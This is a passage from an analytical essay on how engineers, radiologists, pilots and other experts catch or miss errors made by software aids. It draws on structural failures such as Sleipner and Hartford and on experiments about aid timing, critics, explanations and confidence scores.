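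The rule came from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, which drew on an American code of 1971. Its main fault, according to Collins and colleagues, was that it greatly overestimated how much compression along the wall's length strengthened the wall.

Size may have mattered too. A large concrete beam without stirrups fails at a lower shear stress than a small one of the same shape. As the beam fails, it releases energy stored in a strip of concrete, and that energy grows with the square of the beam's depth. The energy needed to crush the concrete grows only in proportion to the depth, so a deeper beam gives way at a lower stress. Dönmez and Bažant (2018), in *Critique of Critical Shear Crack Theory (CSCT) for fib Model Code Articles*, give the formula approved for the 2019 American code:

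*v* = *v*₀ / √(1 + *d*/*d*₀).

Here *v* is the stress at failure, *v*₀ is its value for a very small beam, *d* is the depth and *d*₀ is 10 inches (254 millimetres). The wall in the NAFEMS exercise is 550 millimetres thick, which makes *d* about 500. The formula then gives a strength about 18 percent below that of a test beam 250 millimetres deep. But the old rule gave the wall a capacity of 120 metres, and the wall failed at 65. That gap is much bigger than 18 percent, so size could explain only part of it.

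Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Dönmez and Bažant reject the theory that the Toronto team developed. The team's program, run after the accident, calculated failure at 62 metres, very close to the real figure, but one match with a known result can't settle the disagreement.

Checking the computer's arithmetic would never have revealed a fault in the strength rule, because the program applied the rule as written. Finding the fault required testing concrete until it broke, which Norwegian Contractors did after the sinking. Their full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed the engineers' explanation. Physical tests can also mislead if the specimens are too small. Bažant and Becq-Giraudon, in *Size Effect in Shear Failure of Reinforced Concrete Beams*, counted about 500 published sets of shear tests, of which only about 20 examined the effect of size.

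### The roof that sagged twice as far as predicted

The arena roof in Hartford, Connecticut, gave visible warning for five years before it collapsed, whereas at Sleipner nothing visible went wrong until the wall broke. The roof was a lattice of steel bars, 91 by 110 metres, resting on four supports. It fell in under heavy snow at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, a few hours after about 5,000 people had left a basketball game.

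*Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) lists the warnings. While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors reported that parts of it were sagging too much. After the builders lifted it into place, it sagged twice as much as the computer analysis had predicted. The engineers replied that differences between theory and reality were to be expected. A subcontractor then couldn't fit the outer panels because the frame was too distorted, and the project manager told him to deal with the problem or be responsible for the delay. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020) adds that a citizen reported the sagging roof less than a year after the arena opened, and that the engineers again expressed confidence in their design.

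The roof sagged twice as much as predicted, a difference too large to dismiss. The frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot instead of the estimated 18, but that would have increased the sag by only about 28 percent. A model can sometimes predict the wrong sag but the right stresses. Guidance from the French civil engineering association AFGC notes that this may happen when a model contains only one material and someone enters the wrong stiffness for it. But the stiffness of structural steel hardly varies, so this is an unlikely explanation for a steel roof.

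Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated for the city, found that the computer model included only the main bars, not the smaller ones meant to brace them, and applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. The danger was buckling, in which a slender bar under compression bows sideways and gives way. The load a bar can take before it buckles is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between its braces, so the outer top bars, braced every 30 feet instead of every 15, had only a quarter of the buckling strength. Some carried more than nine times the load they could safely bear.

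Bluma's *6 Hours from Catastrophe*, a course for practising engineers, reports that the investigators found the program had calculated the forces correctly for the simplified model, but that nobody had taken buckling into account. The error was in what the engineers had used the program to calculate.

The investigators' report only partly supports the usual moral of this case, that the engineers trusted the computer over their eyes. It criticises the model and says the visible bowing of the outer bars should have been a "red flag" to the inspectors. It also puts much of the blame on inspection, because no full-time structural engineer with experience of such roofs was on site. The engineers' dismissive reply comes from a book published in 1992, and their firm disputed the investigators' findings. The parties settled out of court, so no judge examined the engineers' reasoning.

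Investigators also disagreed about what broke first. Loomis, Loomis and colleagues thought the bars had twisted as they buckled, citing the sagging seen during construction. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard. Both main investigations still concluded that the roof had started to fail as soon as it was finished.

### What each check can find

The two accidents make a useful test of the profession's standard checks, because the errors were so different.

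| Check | Sleipner's shear force | Hartford's buckling |
|---|---|---|
| Compare total load with total support | Only if done for the single wall | No, the forces balanced |
| Redraw the model with smaller pieces | Probably | No, the omitted bars would still be missing |
| Short hand calculation | Yes | Yes, using the real distance between braces |
| Benchmark problem with a known answer | Yes, with similarly skewed pieces | No |
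| Independent engineer | Probably, with a separate calculation | Probably, according to the investigators |
| Measure or test the real structure | Yes, at full scale | Yes, but the engineers dismissed the result |

Redrawing the model with smaller pieces takes more judgement than it seems. In the NAFEMS exercise, a common way of reading forces from the stresses needed 32 pieces along each edge to get within 5 percent, even on a simple part of the wall. At a sharp inside corner, where the theoretical stress is infinite, the shear forces read on either side still differed by about 20 percent of the true value with the smallest pieces. An engineer who tried this would at least have noticed that the results kept changing as the pieces got smaller. But smaller pieces can't correct an error caused by something the model leaves out.

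Britain's confidential reporting scheme, Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS), has published reports of some errors that engineers caught in time. Building Engineer's *Concern over construction sequence of concrete frame* describes a multi-storey building in which a thick floor, called a transfer slab, carried columns that didn't continue to the ground. A reviewer from another firm added up the weight on those columns in the ordinary way and found that the computer model showed only about a third of it.

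The model treated the building as if it had been built all at once, with the concrete already hardened, so the upper floors acted as a stiff frame from which the columns partly hung. In reality, builders pour the lower floors first, before the frame above exists to support anything. About 80 percent of the load was the building's own weight, so even if the finished frame had carried all the rest, the columns would have carried more than twice what the model showed. A check of total load against total support would have passed, because the missing weight was carried elsewhere in the model. The original designer accepted the criticism and changed the design.

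Nobody did such a calculation for a slab in a large private house. According to Building Engineer's *Cross Report*, the designers modelled a block wall standing on the slab as solid concrete, so in the model the wall acted as a deep beam and helped hold up the slab. The builders put in about half the steel the slab needed, and the mistake was discovered when the wall cracked. A quick look at the stresses in the wall would have revealed it, because they were far too high for blockwork, but the designers were presumably looking only at the slab.

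Livesey (2025), the scheme's head of operations, uses the same case as a warning in *What we're learning from CROSS*. Nobody did basic hand calculations or independently reviewed the model, and no experienced person oversaw the final drawings. Building Engineer's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling* advises using the simplest model that is reasonably practicable and, with rare exceptions, entering block walls only as weight. A reviewer there had tried to make several programs treat such walls realistically and found it possible but fiddly.

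A second engineer's review does not always catch a wrong stress calculation. Building Engineer's *CROSS UK* describes staircases in a public building whose steel end plates, in one engineer's judgement, should have been two to three times thicker. The design software's calculations were basically meaningless because they were based on a different kind of bending from that in the real plates. Both the project's structural engineer and the certifying engineer missed this. A checker who only confirms that the inputs were entered correctly will not find this kind of error.

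It also matters who employs the checker. On the day Sleipner sank, Norwegian Contractors told Shell that the same analysis error affected Draugen, a platform then under construction. Shell stopped the work and ordered analyses from its own staff and from outside. Construction resumed after about three months, when these analyses agreed with the builder's physical tests. Shell's manager for the base had had "boundless confidence" in the builder, but from then on he had independent experts test all the important conclusions.

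Benchmark problems, which have known answers, show whether a program works and how finely an engineer needs to divide a similar structure, but they don't test everything in the program. In a report from CROSS (2026), a user found wrong data for one steel section in a program's built-in catalogue. A benchmark would miss that error unless it used the same section, whereas comparing the entry with the manufacturer's printed table would find it at once. CROSS (2025) also published a concern that outdated software may be giving unsafe results. A program that passed a benchmark years ago could still give unsafe results if the design rules have since changed.

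Errors can also arise when engineers transfer results between two programs that each work properly. Building Engineer's *CROSS UK Report 1301* describes how reviewers found engineers entering column forces from a finite element model into spreadsheets meant only for evenly loaded floors.

Software could do some of the checking. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), from the Norwegian research institute that advised Statoil's investigators, called for commercial programs to warn users automatically when there was a risk of error. *Finding Hidden Modelling Errors and Inaccuracies in Your Analysis Results* (2018) reports that larger models and automated model-building had made users' mistakes harder to see, and presents numerical methods for locating those mistakes. Such methods could plausibly have flagged Sleipner's skewed pieces. They are less likely to help with a roof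 whose bracing is missing from the model, because the program has no information about what the engineer left out.

### How often do engineers catch these errors?

Nobody knows how often checks catch such errors. CROSS has published more than 1,000 reports in twenty years, but reporting is voluntary, so a catch rate can't be calculated from them. There seems to be no published experiment in which practising engineers received models with planted errors, as radiologists have received films with known cancers. The case for hand calculations therefore rests on mechanics and individual examples. The mechanics are very solid, because a wall under water pressure has to push back with a force equal to the water's, however the stresses are calculated.

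Engineers may not do the sum, or may not believe the result. One CROSS report describes a finite element model that showed a force that did not exist. Someone noticed the error and raised it, but the engineer responsible was reluctant to check.

There is little sign of skill erosion at Sleipner. The profession could still design a whole platform by hand in 1991, and did so under great pressure. The people using the aid could have caught the error but didn't. The more recent British cases are harder to classify. The reviewer who found the missing column loads blamed the designers' inexperience, poor checking and too much reliance on software. CROSS's experts found it disturbing that no one in the office or on site had noticed anything odd about a slab with half its steel missing. Those engineers may never have learned what a normal amount of steel looks like, or they may have known but not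 looked at the drawing.

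## Does it matter whether the aid answers first, answers second or only criticises?

An engineer who estimates the force on a wall before reading the computer's figure can compare the two. An engineer who reads the computer's figure first may only ask whether it looks reasonable, despite having the same information. If the order alone changes how many errors experts catch, an organisation could make an aid safer without making it more accurate.

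Designers have four main arrangements to choose from:

- The aid proposes first, so the expert sees an answer before forming one. The radiologists who received a suggested grade with each mammogram worked this way.
- The expert commits first, by recording an answer before seeing the aid's, and may then change it.
- The aid answers on request and shows nothing until the expert asks.
- The aid is a critic, which comments on the expert's own answer, often only when it finds a fault. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes critics as programs that take in a problem and the user's partial or final solution and return a critique. A language model that reads a doctor's notes in the background and reports only possible mistakes is a critic too.

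### The same mammography software, shown or hidden

The cleanest test keeps the software the same and changes only when its marks appear. Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013), in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, asked nine screening radiologists and three residents to look for cancerous masses in 200 examinations. Of these, 63 had a mass that screening had found, 17 had a mass that screening had missed, 20 were false alarms and 100 were normal.

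Each reader read the set twice. In one round, they recorded their findings, switched on the software's marks, and recorded their findings again. In the other, the marks stayed hidden unless a reader queried a spot they were unsure about. If the software had marked that spot, the mark appeared with a score for how suspicious the spot was.

The researchers measured what share of the cancers readers located at false-alarm rates from 0 to 20 percent, the range typical of screening. Before switching on the marks, readers located about 57 percent of the cancers, averaged over that range, and they did no better afterwards. When they could query individual spots, they located about 62 percent. The published scores are 0.57 and 0.62, which must be on a scale from 0 to 1 because the raw area under the curve over that range cannot exceed 0.2.

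That gain was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the test compares querying with unaided reading, not with the ordinary marks. The unaided score comes from readers who knew that the marks would follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, describe how this could make a first search less thorough. If that happened here, the score of 0.57 understates how well readers perform without the aid, and the measured gain is too large.

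An earlier experiment avoids this problem because the readers worked with and without the software in separate sessions. In *Using Computer Aided Detection in Mammography as a Decision Support*, Samulski, Hupse and colleagues (2010) report that average sensitivity at false-alarm rates below 10 percent rose from 25.1 to 34.8 percent when readers could query the software. Sensitivity was low partly because the cases were hard. Of the 120 cases, 40 had a mass that the original screening had missed, and five of the nine readers were not radiologists. Querying added almost no time, as readers took 85.9 seconds a case with the software and 84.7 without it.

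The marks were originally meant to point out cancers that readers had overlooked. Hidden marks can't do this, because a reader won't query a cancer they haven't noticed. But readers also have to judge what they notice. In the later British trial, they dismissed 16 cancers that the tool had correctly marked, so a second opinion may often have helped more than a pointer. Hiding the marks also makes readers search the whole image themselves, and it spares them from having to dismiss false marks on healthy women's images.

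These averages combine cancers that the software found with cancers that it missed, so they can't show how often radiologists caught the cancers it missed. The query system could do harm in those cases, because a radiologist who notices a faint shadow, queries it and gets nothing back might decide that it is harmless.

AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes an experiment that tested for this loss, though in students. Trafton Drew and colleagues had 30 students search mammogram-like images for a perfect letter T among Ls and malformed Ts. When the software failed to mark a perfect T, the students were much less likely to find it. Another 31 students did the same task but saw the software's finding only after selecting a region themselves. The software's misses no longer affected their performance. They did slightly better with the software than without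 it when 10 percent of the images contained a perfect T, and no better when half did.

That is encouraging, but a T is easy to recognise once found, so the students had little reason to defer to the computer about what they had found, whereas a radiologist judging a faint shadow has more. At least one other laboratory experiment found that query-only marks changed neither sensitivity nor specificity.

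In Drew's first experiment, the loss from missing marks was larger when targets were rare. Experiments with an artificially high share of cancers can exaggerate the loss, but this result suggests that they can also understate it. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

### What an early suggestion did to pilots' plans

Airline pilots often have to change their route because of weather. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested three versions of a program that helps them do this on 30 professional pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The first version let pilots sketch a route on a weather map and calculated the fuel and arrival time. The second could also find a route on request, within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The third had the same tools but suggested a route as soon as it detected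 a problem with the original. Ten pilots used each version on the same four cases.

| Number of pilots out of ten | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: worked out more than one route | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 2: took the faster northern route | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one type of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: took the dangerous route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

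In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way, and every pilot went around the north side. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther north.

Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. Pilots who sketched the route had to choose it one leg at a time, and they had to zoom in for the leg nearest the storm. At that scale they saw how close the storm would be and began to talk about what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Nearly all of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. The researchers admitted that they had made the same oversight, because they had not predicted that the sketchers would stay farther from the storm.

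All the routes in that case were acceptable. In the second case, the suggestions clearly helped. Headwinds made the southern route slower, but three of the sketchers never looked at the winds, and four chose that route. Their flights needed about 3 percent more fuel and eight more minutes.

The researchers had chosen the third case because the program would get it wrong. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so when told to avoid all turbulence and rain, it proposed flying between two severe thunderstorms in Texas that might merge. Human factors researchers call this kind of failure brittleness. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, says it occurs because designers cannot anticipate every situation.

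Four pilots accepted the automatic suggestion, while one sketcher found and chose the same route himself. With ten pilots in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p about 0.3). How the four came to accept the suggestion is more informative than the count.

Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out more than one type of route, more than in either of the other groups. The early suggestion therefore didn't stop them from considering alternatives, as it may have done in the first case. But several of them judged an alternative more strictly than the suggestion they already had. They drew a western route, which was better, and rejected it after seeing moderate turbulence predicted near the end of it. Then they went back to the computer's route without asking what would happen there if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards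 that he preferred the western route.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. People with the weak kind follow an aid without looking at evidence against it, while those with the strong kind know about the evidence and follow the aid anyway. Delaying the suggestion should reduce weak automation bias, because people have to look at the evidence to form their own answer. It is less clear that a delay would help someone who has seen the evidence and still defers.

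The second and third cases together are enough to apply the break-even rule roughly. Compared with sketching, the automatic suggestion increased the share of good choices by 40 percentage points when it was right (*g*) and reduced it by 30 when it was wrong (*l*). It would therefore increase the number of good choices if it was right more than 43 percent of the time. But the good suggestion saved eight minutes, while the bad one sent the aircraft between two thunderstorms. If accepting the bad suggestion is a hundred times as serious as missing the good one, the suggestions have to be right more than about 98.7 percent of the time to be worth having.

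Layton and colleagues proposed keeping the suggestions but having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They warned that pilots might then consider only the routes shown and miss a better one, or not notice that one of those routes was bad.

An experiment with engine fires found a much larger difference between two kinds of aid. Jovchevski and colleagues describe how Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave some pilots in a simulator an automated checklist that wrongly told them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Seventy-five percent did so, although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional paper checklist, 25 percent shut down the wrong engine. A paper checklist can't detect which engine is burning, so pilots have to work that out first. But it also can't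 give wrong advice about which engine is burning, so the experiment is better evidence of the harm a wrong proposal does than of when a proposal should appear.

### A critic in the blood bank

Before a transfusion, a hospital laboratory checks whether the patient has antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. A technologist mixes the patient's plasma with a panel of red cells that carry known antigens, the molecules that antibodies bind to. If a cell with a particular antigen doesn't react, the patient probably lacks the matching antibody and the technologist can rule it out, although a weak antibody may be present without producing a visible reaction.

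*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) is an older study that the publisher put online in 2020. It gave 32 certified technologists a program in one of two roles. The program either completed steps of the analysis whenever they asked, or monitored them as they did the steps and criticised their work. Technologists made 29 percent more errors when the program did the steps for them than when it criticised their work. This pilot study compared the two roles only with each other, so it doesn't show how either compares with working unaided.

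A program that only criticises has an advantage when its rules are incomplete. Suppose a patient has a weak antibody and the rules don't account for weak antibodies. If the program eliminates antibodies itself, it may cross off the right one, and the technologist, who never worked through that step, may not think of it again. If the program only criticises, the technologist has already looked at the reaction and may have kept the antibody on the list. At worst, the program then flags this as an error, and the technologist has to decide between two answers, though they may still accept the program's.

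A critic also needs less knowledge than an aid that has to solve the whole problem. It can point out that a technologist ruled out an antibody without testing a suitable cell, even if it cannot identify the patient's antibody itself. DRDC Valcartier considers critics suitable for open-ended work partly for this reason and partly because they suit people unwilling to hand the decision to an aid.

The blood bank result seems to conflict with the mammography experiments, because the program acted only on request in both. The results probably differ because people asked it to do different things. A radiologist who queries a spot has already found it and wants an opinion. The blood bank technologists asked the program to do part of their analysis, and the pilots in the middle group asked it for an entire route. Asking for a finished answer is much the same as letting the aid answer first, with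 a short delay.

The software can also check the radiologist's findings after they are made. *Validation of radiologists' findings by computer-aided detection (CAD) software* did this for breast ultrasound, with eight readers and 120 examinations. Like the query system, this kind of check can help only with what the reader has already found.

### Forcing a first answer

Experts don't always form their own view when an aid allows them to, so some designers have tried to make them do so. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 online participants, who had to replace one ingredient in a meal to reduce the meal's carbohydrates. Some participants had to give an answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some had to click to see it. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the AI's answer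 and an explanation.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, which is a drawback in a safeguard meant for a whole workforce. The participants weren't experts, so the experiment shows that a forced step can change how people use advice, but not how much it would help a radiologist.

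The extra time needed to record a first answer is easy to estimate for a particular job. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 cases a day, the aid is wrong on two of them, and recording a first answer takes 30 seconds per case. This adds 50 minutes a day. If it raises the catch rate from 50 to 75 percent, the radiologist catches one more error every two days, for 100 minutes of extra work. That might be worthwhile for a missed cancer, but not for a wrongly coded expense claim. The step would add much less time if radiologists had to record their findings anyway.

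Designers could also require the step only for the most serious decisions, if they know in advance which those are. They can't limit it to the cases the aid gets wrong, because an aid that could identify those cases would not need the check.

More recent proposals add the obstacle after the aid has answered. Jovchevski and colleagues argue for "epistemic friction", meaning features that slow people down enough to think about whether to accept a recommendation. They suggest reflection machines, which are meant to make users reconsider their decision, and defeaters, named after a philosophical term for information that undermines a reason to believe something. Their argument is partly ethical, because they think people who defer to a machine against the evidence fail in a duty to use their own judgement. It doesn't establish whether the tools raise the catch rate, which needs the same sort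 of experiment as hidden marks.

### When experts go first and still miss the error

Someone in a hurry can go straight to the aid's answer without first examining the case. The readers studied by Alberdi and colleagues were told to examine the films before looking at the marks, and they still missed many cancers the software hadn't marked. Software can hide its marks until the reader has recorded a finding, but a tired reader can enter "normal" just to see them.

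Managers can at least check for this when experts record their own answers before seeing the aid's. If a hospital keeps its radiologists' first readings and later learns which women had cancer, it can see whether those readings are getting worse over the years. None of the other arrangements routinely produces such a record. A decline would not show whether radiologists had lost skill or were searching less carefully because they knew help was coming, but either would be worth knowing about. The Finnish accounting firm had no such record and discovered its problem only after removing the software.

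People may also stick to their first answer despite good advice. In the experiment by Hupse and colleagues, readers scored no better after switching on the software's marks, although the same software helped them when they could query it. They may have kept the answers they had already recorded, or the false marks may have offset the benefit of the true ones.

In a 2022 experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found more direct evidence of stubbornness. Radiologists who had to enter a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not slow them down, but they found the AI less useful.

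Experts who stick to their first answer are better protected from the aid's errors but benefit less from its correct answers. By the break-even rule, if the aid is right 90 percent of the time, each point of *g* lost by ignoring good advice must be offset by a nine-point drop in *l*. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the drop must be 99 points. Requiring experts to answer before they see the aid's answer can therefore preserve their ability to catch errors and still lower average accuracy, especially when the aid is very good. An organisation might accept lower average accuracy if the aid's rare errors are much more serious than the ones it prevents.

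An expert can also give up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one. Breast screening programmes could prevent some of this by letting readers add findings after seeing the computer's marks but not withdraw any. If the computer failed to mark a cancer that the reader had already recorded, the finding would still stand. But readers would also have to keep their false alarms, so more healthy women would have further tests. A milder rule would let readers withdraw a finding only if they gave a reason that did not mention the computer.

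A critic's silence is hard to interpret. Suppose a technologist gets 10 percent of cases wrong, and the critic flags four-fifths of those errors and never flags a correct answer. In 100 cases it is silent on 92, of which two are wrong, so its silence lowers the chance of an error from 10 percent to about 2, and the technologist can reasonably find that reassuring. But if a case involves a kind of error outside the critic's knowledge, its silence leaves the chance of an error unchanged, and the technologist can't tell the two situations apart because the screen is blank in both.

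The autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* was a critic of this kind. Its silence was no evidence that the receiver was right, because its own estimate had the same error. A critic that listed the data it had compared would have given the officers a chance to notice that none of it came from outside the ship.

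## Do explanations, confidence scores and raw data help experts catch errors?

Designers add explanations, confidence scores and raw data to decision aids in the hope that experts will catch more errors. On the *Royal Majesty*, a list of the data behind the cross-check would have made the autopilot's wrong position easier to test. A description of how the autopilot calculated the position, or a note that it was 99 percent certain, would only have made it more convincing.

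Verification cost is the time and effort needed to find out whether an aid's output is right. A check is worth making if

*p*·*d*·*H* > *c*,

where *p* is the expert's estimate of the chance that the aid is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *H* is the harm that catching it would prevent, and *c* is the verification cost. Suppose an engineer thinks a program gets one calculation in 100 wrong, and an uncaught error takes ten hours to put right. A check that always reveals the error is then worth up to six minutes. If it reveals only half the errors, it is worth three. If a persuasive explanation convinces the engineer that the program is wrong only once in 500 calculations, even the perfect check is worth just 72 seconds, although the program is no more accurate than before.

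Few people do this calculation at work, but it shows why a display that lowers *c* or raises *d* should help experts catch errors, while one that only lowers *p* should hinder them.

### Where the ice is, or what to do about it

Ice on an aircraft's wing can make the wing stall, so that it no longer produces enough lift. Ice can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. Pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps. Telling the two apart can be hard, partly because pilots often can't see the tailplane. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report a survey in which 93 percent of 386 regional airline pilots relied mainly on looking for ice.

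Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two displays for a system that detects ice. The status display showed where the ice was, and the command display recommended a response. The researchers randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots, nine to each display and nine to neither. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking caused by ice. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had it on the tailplane and four had none. The displays were right 70 percent of the time.

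Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, give stall rates for the two displays combined. Pilots without a display stalled in 30 percent of cases. With a display, they stalled in 18 percent when the information was right and 89 percent when it was wrong. By the break-even rule, a display with these effects has to be right about 83 percent of the time to prevent more stalls than it causes. At 70 percent, pilots would stall in about 39 percent of cases, which is worse than having no display. (This assumes that the published rates apply to all the approaches.)

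Both displays helped when they were right, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm on the command display and when the icing was unfamiliar. One likely reason is that pilots can check a reported ice location against what they feel, because wing ice tends to shake the airframe and tailplane ice tends to shake the controls. To check a recommended response, they first have to work out which kind of ice would call for it. The command display also saves pilots from having to get from a diagnosis to a response themselves, which is when they might have noticed the error.

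The status display still showed only the software's conclusion rather than raw data, and pilots who believed a wrong location could then choose the wrong response on their own. Bragg and colleagues think a command may be better when the pilot has to act at once, even if some commands are wrong, and a status display may be better when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle which display to use for a stall close to the ground, where the pilot has to act at once and a wrong action would be very serious.

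### When can an explanation expose a wrong answer?

Many AI explanations show which parts of the input most influenced the output. For an X-ray, this is usually a heatmap that colours those areas. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested heatmaps on 457 hospital clinicians, who judged from written cases and chest X-rays whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The study also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them, but the gap between those two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

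The models in that experiment are old now, but a more accurate model would have the same basic problem, because a heatmap shows where the software found its evidence, not whether the patient has pneumonia. A clinician who notices that the coloured area is irrelevant has a reason to ignore the software, but still has to make the diagnosis without its help.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, also in 2023, got better results in five experiments with 731 participants, in which a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. On hard mazes, participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when the AI also drew its path, because tracing a path is much quicker than finding one. On easy mazes, the path made little difference. Participants also relied on the AI less blindly when the explanation was easier to follow or a correct answer earned them more money, as the inequality predicts for a lower *c*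 and a higher *H*.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) turned this into a general theory that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. The paper draws a comparison with a class of computer science problems whose answers can be much easier to check than to find. For example, deciding whether three colours are enough to colour every point in a network, with no two linked points the same, can take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network. But anyone given a colouring can check it by looking at each link once.

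Their two examples both highlight words in a text. In the first, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that fact in a trusted source, so the reader can confirm the answer immediately. In the second, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reader can confirm that the praise is there, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, so the highlighting makes a wrong answer more believable.

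Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, the pair did better than either alone, but did just as well when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern is suspiciously neat, and Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how the studies had turned out. Whether a person with an AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone is also a different measure from the share of the AI's errors the person catches. A person could catch many of a very accurate AI's errors and still do slightly worse overall than the AI alone by rejecting some of its correct answers. Testing the theory would require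 a study in which someone else rates the explanations before seeing any results.

An explanation that experts can check may still settle only part of the question. If an AI shows a valid path through a maze, a person can confirm that it reaches an exit, but not that the exit is the nearest one. Fok and Weld suggest that the AI would have to show the shortest path to every exit to establish that. An invalid path shows that the AI's argument fails, but there may still be another way out. Fok and Weld also discuss software that presents evidence for and against several answers instead of defending one, much as Layton and colleagues proposed for pilots' routes.

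Catching an error also doesn't correct it. Suppose an explanation lets experts recognise every wrong answer, and they then solve those cases themselves. If the AI is right on a share *r* of cases and the experts are right on a share *s* of the rest, overall accuracy is *r* + (1 − *r*)·*s*. With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, experts who can solve 80 percent of the remaining cases reach 98 percent, and those who can solve half reach 95 percent. Both groups notice every error, but the second leaves more than twice as many patients with a wrong answer, so skill erosion can still do harm when explanations are good.

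### What does a confidence score add?

A confidence score can help an expert decide which answers to check, though it doesn't make any single answer easier to check. Suppose an aid produces 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and an expert has time to examine 20. Choosing those 20 at random would catch two errors on average. If eight of the wrong answers are among the 20 with the lowest scores, the expert catches eight by examining those instead. But if an unfamiliar kind of case leads the aid to give all its wrong answers high scores, examining the lowest-scored answers catches none, which is worse than choosing at random.

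A confidence score can also be accurate on average without helping experts find errors. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time could attach "90 percent" to every answer, which would give the expert no reason to check one answer before another.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration and effective use of decision aids*, also studied an aid for flying in ice. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. One group knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response.

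However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which confidence information did not help. Participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for a task, and they were better at deciding when to follow the system's advice if they had information about its reasoning, but not if they had information about its confidence. One possible reason for the different results is that a low confidence score is more useful to a pilot, who can also go by the feel of the aircraft, than to someone with no other evidence. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and probably the quality of the scores.

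The score can be misleading. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, low scores may have helped readers dismiss false marks, but the product didn't adequately warn them about the cancers it missed, and they recalled far fewer of those cancers with the AI than without it. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of that drop came from the scores. A better test would attach high scores to an aid's wrong answers for some experts and low scores to the same answers for others.

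A precise number may also influence people more than it should. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* makes this argument about software that estimates how much of an essay AI wrote. A result such as 87 percent looks authoritative even to teachers who know the software makes mistakes, and they see it before they have assessed the essay in detail. Teachers usually can't watch the student write, so they have little to check the number against.

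### "Cancer Present", "Cancer Likely" or nothing at all

Some newer mammography software displays a verdict next to the image instead of marking a spot on it. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested how the wording of this verdict affects people, using 152 participants from a university panel. After some training, each participant looked for cancer in 300 mammograms, 30 of which had a cancer added with image-editing software.

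In the first experiment, images the software flagged carried the message "Cancer Present" and the others had no message. The second used "Cancer Likely" instead. In the third and fourth, the unflagged images also carried a message, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so "Cancer Present" was wrong 82 percent of the time. "Cancer Likely" also overstated the chance of cancer in a flagged image, which was 18 percent. "Cancer Absent" was wrong on 10 of 190 images, or about 5 percent.

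Participants missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only flagged images did (p = 0.007). On unflagged images, "Cancer Absent" gave participants no more information than a blank space, but it seems to have made them less willing to report a cancer.

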